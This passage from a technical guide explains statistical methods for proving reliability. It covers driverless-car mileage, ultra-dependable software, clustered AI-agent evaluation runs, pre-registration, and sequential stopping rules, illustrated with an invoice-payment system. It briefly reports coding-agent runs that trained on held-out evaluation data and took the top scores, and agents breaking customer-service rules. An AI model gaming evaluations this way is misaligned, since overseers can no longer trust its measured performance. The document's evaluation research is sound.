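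Their human rates, however, count crashes or deaths instead of crashed vehicles, the mismatch of units described earlier, which makes the required distances too long. Correcting this for reported crashes would cut the failure-free distance from 1.6 million miles to about 0.9 million. For a small fleet, the distances for deaths are also somewhat too long, but correcting them would not come close to reducing 11 billion miles to a practical distance.

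*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the mileage estimates from RAND (Kalra and Paddock's employer), Mobileye and Volvo assume a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, because even the safer fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, but the error is serious for large improvements. For a fleet 90% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 70 million miles, while an exact calculation gives about 435 million. Human drivers would average less than one death over 70 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would not show that the fleet was safer.

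If Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles included no deaths, they would only just support a claim that it matches human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died in that many miles. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths in the areas where it drives.

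Differences in injury rates take much less data to detect. At the injury crash rates that Waymo publishes, a test of 2 million miles would very probably have detected a difference from human drivers.

Waymo's miles are also consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, which concerned what a developer could prove before putting cars on sale. Waymo collected its miles while carrying passengers and over many software releases. It says that splitting the miles by release would reduce the analysis's statistical power. So it has strong evidence about its service as a whole and much less about the software its cars run today.

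### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft designers work to a still stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend that figure as reasonable in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Even at that rate, a single critical system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

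By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a target of at most one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. If a fleet has a 10% chance of a failure during its lifetime at the target rate, it flies about 100 million hours in total, so the test would take the lifetimes of about thirty such fleets.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate λ and revises them as evidence comes in. Their observer begins by giving every possible rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability of surviving another *t* hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the observer's belief gives

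P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a one-half probability of running for another t₀ hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has a 1 in 2 chance of running for another 1,000 without failing and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10,000.

An observer who starts with better grounds for confidence gains surprisingly little from a short test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours must have put that chance at 46% before the test. Whether earlier evidence can justify such a belief is a separate problem, which arises again whenever a company updates a system.

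Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, was ten times stricter. One copy of a system that exactly met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

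Repairing faults during testing doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults tend to be found first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a military command system, the total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, the ratio had risen to 70.

All these figures assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changes during use, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, with the system in the state it would have reached by then. A learning component therefore makes their 1993 limits tighter. For B, testers would have to test the memory as it stands after a week, a month and a year, using thousands of separate payments for each.

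In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid after two decades, and some requirements had become even harder to prove. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million demands, while the system for a proposed new reactor needed 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, supporting the first figure takes 30 million demands without a failure, and supporting the second takes 3 billion.

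They also corrected other writers who believed they had set a fixed limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, below which nobody could prove a failure rate. The rate anyone can prove depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for, and cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the test equipment and the method of checking answers can be trusted.

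### Accelerated tests and substitute events

Running tests faster than real time helps most with systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to reach its expected first failure. A system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years, and a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days.

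A payment system can be tested quickly, since the company can replay a year of old invoices overnight. Checking whether each answer was right is slower, and Butler and Finelli warn that this step often takes longer than the computation. At five minutes an invoice, checking 30,000 would take 2,500 hours of staff time. The company can avoid this work by replaying invoices whose correct payment is already known, provided that neither the models' training data nor the system's memory contains the answers.

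Another way to reduce the data needed is to count a more common event instead of the rare one. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. About a million crash-free miles would then be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still keep crashes from becoming fatal. But Google's test cars had already had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, though most were minor.

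The larger assumption is that the ratio of deaths to crashes is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's figures suggest that such ratios can change. About 1 in 18 of the injury crashes expected from human drivers would be serious. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have been serious, but only 3 were. In this case the cars did better than the substitute predicted, but another system might have few minor crashes and a high share of severe ones.

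In the payment system, the obvious near-miss is an invoice that the first model misreads. Counting misreadings could help compare two versions of A if a similar share of them leads to wrong payments in both. It would be a poor way to compare A with B, because B's checker exists to stop misreadings from becoming wrong payments.

Testers can also look for hard cases instead of waiting for them to occur. In scenario-based testing of driverless cars, for example, the tester arranges for a pedestrian to step out or another car to run a red light. To get an overall failure rate, the tester weights the result for each class of situation by how often that class occurs in use, as in the earlier calculation for new suppliers.

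This can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose 1% of invoices carry new bank details for an existing supplier. If B handles 3,000 of these without an error, the rule of three puts its failure rate on them below 1 in 1,000, so such invoices add at most 1 failure per 100,000 payments overall. Finding 3,000 of them in the ordinary flow would take 300,000 payments.

This works only if the company knows how common each class is. If invoices with new bank details rise from 1% to 3% of the total, their contribution to the overall failure rate triples. The tests also provide no evidence about the other 99% of invoices, so they can replace a general test only if the company has good reason to think failures are concentrated in the class it chose.

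A bridge that can carry a heavy load can also carry a light one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity, found in other branches of engineering, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. B could handle every forged invoice correctly and still fail on an ordinary one with an unusual date format.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) calls for a proper statistical basis for scenario-based testing. It argues that current practice cannot establish when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether testing on scenarios improves safety more than driving ordinary miles, or how an imperfect simulator affects the result.

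Scenario tests can find faults faster or more slowly than ordinary driving, as a simple model shows. Suppose a car has one fault, confined to one of ten classes of situation, and the testers divide their effort equally among the ten. If that class makes up 1% of real driving, the testers encounter it ten times as often as they would in ordinary driving. If it makes up half of real driving, they encounter it only a fifth as often.

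Simulation makes it easy to test many scenarios, but it assumes that the simulated system fails as often as the real one. Waymo cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people have, but not about crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample contains none.

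More runs don't remove a simulator's bias. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. The simulator meets the requirement only after its developers improve it. Another 50,000 runs then give a rate of 2.83%, with an interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

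That narrow interval is for the simulator's failure rate. The real rate could still differ by the permitted 2 points, so it could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. For the payment system, which has a failure rate of 0.2%, a simulator that never produced a failure would be within the same tolerance. Zhao and colleagues recognise that their method needs more work for rare failures, since a small real sample will usually contain none. Estimating a real rate of 0.2% to within 20%, in order to check the simulator against it, would take about 96 real failures, or 48,000 real payments.

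## Repeated runs and clustered failures in tests of AI agents

Running an AI agent again on an existing task takes much less work than writing a new task and a way to score it. The second run can also turn out differently, because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random.

Turning off random sampling doesn't make an agent reliable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) turned it off for three small models on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. Two models became more consistent and one became less consistent. With sampling off, the three models had average success rates of 26% to 29%, but they solved only 17% to 21% of the tasks on all three attempts.

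### Why 500 runs are not 500 independent trials

Suppose agent C attempts 100 tasks five times each. It always succeeds on 60 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 40, so its average success rate is 80%. If the 500 runs were independent, the standard error of that average would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be 80% plus or minus 3.5 points.

But runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. The within-task correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of the tasks, 60% have a success rate 0.2 above the average and 40% have one 0.3 below it, so the variance between tasks is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The correlation is therefore 0.06/0.16 = 0.375.

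The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average. With *m* runs on each task, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-task correlation

For agent C this is 1 + 4 × 0.375 = 2.5, so the 500 runs give the same precision as 200 independent runs, and the interval widens to plus or minus 5.5 points.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, arrive at the same variance by adding two parts:

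variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / (number of tasks) + (variance within tasks) / (number of runs)

More runs on the same tasks reduce only the second part. If C made 50 attempts at each task, 5,000 in all, the margin would fall only from 5.5 points to 4.9. One attempt at each of 500 tasks would reduce it to 3.5.

These margins treat the 100 tasks as a sample from a larger population of tasks. For a claim about only those 100 tasks, the first part of the variance drops out and the margin is 2.8 points. The simple margin of 3.5 points is therefore too narrow for a claim about the larger population and too wide for a claim about the 100 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu found the same pattern in a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The standard error was 7.3 points for the larger population and 2.0 for the 20 tasks, while pooling all 400 runs gave 2.5.

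Real agents show clustering of about this size. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 15 tasks, with five attempts at each task under each of three conditions. It reports that intervals calculated over attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals that account for clustering by task. With five attempts per task, that implies a design effect of about 2.25 and a within-task correlation of about 0.3. The gap can be larger. One small model passed 58 of 75 attempts with access to tools. An interval over attempts would run from about 67% to 85%, but the paper's clustered interval runs from 57% to 93%.

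Tasks can also cluster. Milletarì and Kundu grouped them into scenarios, with the tasks in each scenario sharing a set of tools and a setting such as retail or banking. They tested a language model on five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each, before and after further training. The success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points in banking support, by 3.9 in retail and by around 9 in each of the other three.

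The average gain across the five business scenarios is 9 points, and combining the published standard errors gives a margin of about 1 point. Those errors are roughly what variation between runs alone would produce if each model attempted every task 20 times, so the margin suits a claim about those tasks. For a claim about business scenarios in general, the sample is only the five gains, and their spread gives a margin of nearly 5 points. This wider margin is valid only if the scenarios were chosen more or less at random.

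An agent's habits are another reason tasks may not be independent. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do a calculation and then stop without saving the file the task asked for. An agent with this habit could fail a spreadsheet task, a database task and a reporting task in the same way. *ProbeAgent* tests for such habits with new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. Its 347 test environments were built from only 14 original tasks, so anyone who used such a collection to estimate a failure rate would have to treat environments from the same original as a cluster.

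### Clustered failures in the payment counts

In the payment system, the natural cluster is the supplier, because one wrong account number in B's memory can misdirect many invoices. Even a small correlation within suppliers can double the variance. A correlation of 0.11 is enough with ten invoices per supplier, and 0.01 is enough with 100.

B's failure rate was 0.4 times A's. If failures are independent, the variance of the logarithm of that ratio is roughly 1/20 + 1/8 = 0.175, which gives an interval from 0.18 to 0.91 (the exact method used earlier gave 0.15 to 0.95). If clustering doubles the variance to 0.35, the interval runs from about 0.13 to 1.28. Because this interval includes 1, the company can no longer say that B's failure rate was lower. By this approximation, a 25% increase in the variance would have been enough for the interval to include 1.

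The company can roughly gauge the problem from its own log. In the earlier case, one bad memory entry caused five of B's eight wrong payments. If the other three were unrelated, the estimated variance of the count is the sum of the squared cluster sizes, 25 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 28, compared with 8 for independent failures. Even if A's failures were all independent, the interval for the ratio would then run from about 0.1 to 1.6. Four clusters are too few for a precise estimate, but the company learns that B's eight wrong payments came from four separate mistakes. Road tests have the same problem, as the excess variation in California's disengagement counts showed.

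### Success on every attempt

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. The measure pass^k is the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of them succeeds.

Compare C with an agent D that has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both have an average of 80%.

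| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: always succeeds on 60% of tasks, half the time on the rest | 80% | 99% | 61% |
| D: succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | nearly 100% | 33% |

An operator could find C's 40 doubtful tasks and give them to staff. D does not get any task right every time, but if the operator can check results easily and accurately, retrying helps D slightly more than C.

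The estimate of pass^k for a task with *c* successes in *n* runs is the share of possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average. Averaging the success rate over all tasks before raising it to the fifth power is even worse, because it gives 33% for both C and D.

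Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that a strong agent using GPT-5, given ten attempts at each OSWorld task, succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but every time on only about 36%. So on roughly 42% of the tasks, the result of a single run depended partly on luck.

The two measures can rank agents differently. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests, a model with 9 billion parameters had a higher average than one with 4 billion (80.0% against 77.3%) but a lower pass^5 (0.60 against 0.67). With 15 tasks, those pass^5 scores correspond to nine tasks for the larger model and ten for the smaller, so the reversal depends on a single task. Estimating pass^k requires a good number of tasks, just as estimating an average does.

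### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If both agents attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out of the comparison. Suppose an old release solves 70 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 80. Treating these as two separate samples gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. Now suppose that both releases solved 66 of the tasks, both failed on 16, only the new one solved 14, and only the old one solved 4. The 82 tasks on which they agree don't help to show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 18 on which they differ:

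χ² = (14 − 4)² / (14 + 4) = 5.6

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. The coin-tossing test used to compare the 20 and 8 wrong payments gives a 0.03 chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4.

Pairing could make a large difference to the payment comparison if frozen versions of A and B both processed the same 10,000 invoices. If they never failed on the same invoice, A alone would have failed on 20 and B alone on 8, and the p-value would be 0.036, as before. If A also failed on all eight of the invoices B got wrong, A alone would have failed on 12 and B alone on none, and the p-value would be about 0.0005. The totals are the same in both cases, so the log needs to record which invoices each system got wrong.

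McNemar's test needs one result per task from each agent. If each agent runs every task five times, entering the results as 500 pairs would wrongly treat runs of the same task as independent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first reduce each task to whether the agent solved it on every run. By that standard, rewriting the instructions to make the success criteria explicit gave GPT-5 a net gain of 48 tasks, and cosmetic changes to the computer's environment caused a net loss of 20 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This standard treats four successes out of five the same as none, so they also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each task's number of successes.

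Another method is to calculate the difference for each task and then resample the tasks. García-Carrasco and colleagues did this for two versions of a model that store its weights at different precision. Each version's success rate had a margin of about 18 percentage points, so checking whether the two intervals overlap would have been much less precise than pairing the results by task. Treating the results as separate samples would have given the difference a margin of about 25 points, but pairing reduced it to about 9. The difference was 8 points, which is within that margin, so the result remained uncertain.

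### How often a few runs pick the wrong winner

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) mostly repeated a single task. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts which American flights will leave late, and asked the agents to improve it. They scored each result on a million flights that no agent had seen, using the AUC, which is the probability that the program rates a late flight as riskier than a punctual one.

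A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and selects its input. The main study paired three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Smaller and follow-up studies brought the total to 584 runs.

The six average scores spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated how often a comparison based on only three runs of each harness would favor the weaker one. When two harnesses used the same model, this happened in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons.

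The 44% comes from the closest pair, whose averages differed by only 0.0015. That difference is within the margin of error even after about 50 runs of each, so it isn't certain which was weaker, and choosing the wrong one would matter little. The 28% is more informative because it comes from the widest gap between two harnesses on one model. Detecting a gap that size with 80% power would take about 66 runs of each.

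Larger differences can be detected with fewer runs. Moving to a bigger model raised the average score by 0.0091, which would take about 21 runs per model to detect. With a single run of each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

Three runs were more useful for getting a good program than for ranking the agents. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the bigger model did. Before choosing the best run, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected any that broke the rules. This hardly affected the median but greatly affected the top of the ranking. Ten of the 312 runs in the main study had trained on data reserved for evaluation or had calculated features from the batch they were scoring. These ten included the seven highest scores, so picking the top scorer without reading its code would have meant picking a run that broke the rules.

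The exact numbers apply to one task with a continuous score. For pass-or-fail results over many tasks, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two settings, on 500 programming tasks. Scores varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36.

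### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures four properties separately from average success. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The second was a set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which excluded 24 of the original 50 because they contained errors.

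Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. The outcome score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent C scores 0.60 and agent D 0.36. An agent that failed every task would score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Estimating the score from only five runs also tends to make it too high, because a task with a true success rate of one half will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

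Robustness compares the success rate under altered conditions with the normal one. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. Predictability concerns whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Safety combines how often an agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, with how serious the violations are. The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

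Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Recent models' confidence matched their results noticeably better, but on GAIA it did not become better at distinguishing successes from failures. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

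These results support reporting the properties separately, since they did not improve together. They are weaker evidence for ranking models, because each benchmark used only one harness, a language model judged the safety violations, and 26 tasks give wide margins of error.

### Choosing what to resample and what to add

A bootstrap handles most of these designs. To compare two agents:

1. Draw tasks at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
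2. Keep all the runs of both agents on each task drawn.
3. Calculate the difference between the agents.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

The main choice is the unit to draw, which should be the largest unit over which the claim generalises. This means drawing tasks for a claim about other tasks of the same kind, scenarios for a claim about new kinds of work, and suppliers for the payment system. If the claim concerns only the tasks in the test, the analyst should keep all of them and redraw the runs within each. The choice of unit can decide the verdict, as it did for the rate ratio of 0.4, so the company has to make it before seeing the results. Drawing suppliers still leaves out any variation between learning histories, because all of B's runs start from the same memory.

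The bootstrap is unreliable with few units, even if each unit has many runs. García-Carrasco and colleagues used 15 tasks, and they treat their intervals as approximate descriptions of that set.

Whether to add tasks or runs depends on what each costs. For a claim about new tasks, the most economical number of runs per task is

√[(variance within tasks / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

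For agent C, the variances are 0.10 and 0.06. If a new task costs as much as 15 runs, because somebody has to write it and check the answer, about five runs per task is right. If a new task costs no more than a run, one run per task is best. The payment company has a steady supply of new invoices, so it should rarely test the agent on the same one twice, except to estimate pass^k or to find out why the agent fails on a particular invoice.

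Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct a mix of tasks that doesn't represent the work the agent will do. A larger number of tasks doesn't correct it either. Reweighting the results to match real use helps only with the kinds of task the test set contains.

The mix also changes over time. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the unseen flights used to test them came from the same year. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained. The bigger model's advantage also shrank, and detecting it would have taken about 82 runs per model instead of 21. A company that uses old invoices to choose between A and B should therefore set aside the most recent months of invoices and use them only once, to measure the release it has chosen.

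## Fixing the analysis in advance and deciding when to stop

Setting aside recent invoices for a final test helps only if nobody tries several analyses on them and keeps the best one. Pre-registration guards against this by putting the hypothesis, the data rules and the analysis on a dated public record before anyone knows the results. Researchers usually deposit this record with an online registry such as OSF or AsPredicted.

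### What the plan has to contain

A plan for comparing A and B might look like this.

| What to fix | Entry for the payment test |
|---|---|
| Releases | A.1, and B.2 with its memory frozen as of 31 March |
| Failure rule | A payment of the wrong amount, to the wrong account or made twice, of severity 2 or higher |
| Judging | Two auditors who don't know which system paid, and a third if they disagree |
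| Baseline | A.1, with each invoice going to A or B at random from 1 April |
| Exposure | One invoice counts once, however many attempts the system makes |
| Exclusions and reruns | If an outage stops a system before it has read the invoice, run it again and keep that result. Every other result counts |
| Main test | Difference in failure rates, with a 95% interval that resamples suppliers |
| Margin | 5 wrong payments per 10,000, if the company can claim only that B is no worse |
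| Sample size | 23,500 invoices per system, or more if failures are clustered |
| Stopping rule | No test of the difference before the last invoice |
| Changes midway | If a supplier replaces either model, the test ends and starts again from zero |

The plan should also state what the company will do with each possible result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that testers register their decision criteria, the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test could detect and the sampling method before anyone decides on deployment.

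### How free choices produce false findings

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the company tests the difference at the 5% level after every 2,000 payments, stopping at the first significant result or at 10,000 payments. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of a false finding, but the chance of at least one false finding in five tests is about 14%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, gives the chance as 19% for ten tests, 25% for twenty and 37% for a hundred. If testing continues indefinitely, the chance approaches 100%.

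Choices about the analysis have the same effect. The company might choose among three definitions of a failure, four groups of suppliers, two ways of treating late payments and two rules for reruns, which makes 48 possible analyses. If these were independent and the two systems were equally good, the chance of at least one significant result in B's favour would be 70%. The analyses overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still far above the 2.5% for a single test.

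Reruns can distort a comparison more than the other choices because they change the failure count. If A and B each make 20 wrong payments, and an engineer reruns only B's failures because "the server was slow that day", half of them might succeed the second time. B would then have 10 failures and would appear to fail half as often as A.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 such choices, including the model and its version, the memory settings, the wording of the prompt, the tasks, the treatment of refusals and the statistical test. Trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies, and a finished paper usually doesn't mention the abandoned combinations.

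To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results ranged from a reverse effect, through no effect, to anchoring stronger than people usually show. Some of that spread may be real, since anchoring could well be stronger for one question than for another. But a researcher who reported only a few combinations could have supported any of these conclusions.

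Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments requires exact model versions, settings and the full text of every prompt. If another model will score the answers, researchers must register that model and its instructions too. Those who plan to check several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. Researchers must also disclose pilot work, such as how many prompts they tried, because the best of fifteen prompts may have done best by luck.

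### Committing before the next model exists

Registration works best when the data do not yet exist. With a language model that is already released, a researcher can try many prompts and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition to any new release.

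They tried this on two tasks in which the effect was absent. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive days of eating, from people who had received no treatment, and judged which day in each pair had fewer calories. A configuration (a prompt with its settings) counted as misleading if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

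The researchers ran 11 configurations on 14 existing models and registered their plan on 25 March 2026. They then ran the same configurations on six models released later. Their results for each combination give these totals, leaving out combinations without valid answers:

| Task | Misleading results, 14 earlier models | Misleading results, 6 later models |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 21 of 137 (15%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |
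| Diet | 33 of 135 (24%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

On each task, a researcher who was free to search would have found a misleading configuration for 11 of the 13 earlier models with usable answers. If the researcher had instead committed to a misleading configuration and waited for the next model, the false result would usually have failed to recur. It did not recur in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. In the registered test, seven configurations had produced a false result with the last model before registration, and only one of them also did so with Grok 4.20, the first suitable model released afterwards.

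Seven cases from one pair of models are weak evidence. A model choosing between the two days at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so the misleading diet results were no more common than chance would make them, and many probably disappeared because they had been luck. The review results look less like luck. A configuration that misled one model also misled the next in 26% of cases, compared with an overall rate of 12%, so some prompts that bias one model also bias newer ones.

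The method did not hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built differences of known size into the diet data, a repeat with the next model confirmed them about as often as a repeat with the same model. The method required a median wait of about ten days. Waiting without committing to an analysis in advance would not have given the same protection, because four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that produced a misleading result.

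The payment company can get unseen data more easily by using next month's invoices, which do not exist yet. It needs to wait for a new model only if it wants to claim that B's *design* works better regardless of which model it uses.

### A rerun rule and two answers

In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested short rules that interrupt a coding agent when it is about to make a known mistake, such as leaving a server running that will shut down when the agent finishes. A sham version interrupted the agent at the same moments with general advice. The researchers chose in advance to make the real rules versus the sham their main comparison. On 14 tasks with two attempts each, agents succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the real rules and 10 of 28 with the sham.

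During the second round of attempts, the model provider's usage limits stopped many runs before the agent had a fair chance. Before rerunning anything, Agarwal and Jain committed to keeping every fair original result and otherwise using the earliest fair rerun, which prevented them from choosing between results. Writing this selection rule before the failures would have been better still. The rule also left some comparisons uneven. The condition with no rules kept 25 of its 30 original second attempts, while every second attempt in the other conditions came from a later rerun. The main comparison was affected least, because nearly all the second attempts on both sides came from the same round of reruns.

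The real rules raised the success rate by 25 percentage points compared with the sham. Resampling the tasks gave a 95% interval from 7.1 to 46.4 points, which excludes zero. A permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each task's difference to see how often chance produces a gap at least as large, gave a p-value of 0.061. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the two analyses disagree about whether the effect is statistically significant.

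With so few tasks, a permutation test can produce only a few p-values. In a smaller experiment with one of the rules, successes rose from 7 of 21 attempts to 19 of 21, but only five tasks changed, and all five improved. Five random signs all agree one time in sixteen, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.0625, however large the improvement.

Agarwal and Jain report both results and describe the effect as large but not settled. They founded the company that makes the software behind the rules, so publishing the less favourable figure counts in their favour. But a company choosing between A and B needs one answer, so its plan should name the analysis it will use to decide.

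### Looking early without raising the error rate

The plan above forbids any test before the last invoice. This is the simplest way to control false findings, but it could keep a company paying wrong invoices for months after the evidence was clear. Statisticians have developed several ways to test earlier.

Abraham Wald described one in 1945. To apply it to the payments, the company splits them equally between A and B and compares two hypotheses: the failure rates are the same, or B's is half of A's. If they are the same, each failure has a 1/2 chance of coming from A. If B's rate is half of A's, that chance is 2/3. The company keeps a score that starts at 1 and updates it after each failure:

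- a failure by A multiplies the score by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3
- a failure by B multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3

Suppose the company wants 80% power and at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly preferring B. It stops and prefers B when the score reaches 0.80/0.025 = 32. It stops without preferring B when the score falls to 0.20/0.975, or about 0.2. It continues testing while the score is between those limits.

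After 20 failures by A and 8 by B, the score is (4/3)^20 × (2/3)^8 = 12.3. An ordinary test on the same counts gives p = 0.036, but the company would have to continue unless the score had already crossed a limit. Four more failures by A with none by B would be enough to stop.

Wald's method usually ends sooner than a fixed test. If A fails on 0.2% of payments and B on 0.1%, his approximation gives an average of about 43 failures in total, or 14,500 payments per design. The fixed test needs 23,500. If both fail on 0.2%, Wald's method ends after an average of about 6,200 payments per design.

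The disadvantage is that nobody can say in advance when the test will end. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be why the method never became common in clinical trials, since the test can go on indefinitely when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. In theory, the test will almost certainly end eventually, but if B's true reduction were about 30%, roughly a quarter of tests would need more failures than the fixed test was planned to collect.

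In a group-sequential design, the company sets a maximum sample size, schedules a few looks at the data, and uses a stricter threshold than 5% at some or all of them so that the overall chance of a false finding stays at 5%. For five equally spaced looks, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives three common sets of thresholds. Pocock's requires p < 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires p < 0.001 at the first four and p < 0.05 at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and eases to about p < 0.04 at the end. A result of p = 0.036 at 10,000 of the planned 23,500 payments would not have justified stopping under any of them.

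| Design for detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, with 80% power | Average payments per design if B does halve the rate | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| O'Brien and Fleming, five looks | about 19,000 | 24,200 |
| Pocock, five looks | about 19,000 | 28,900 |
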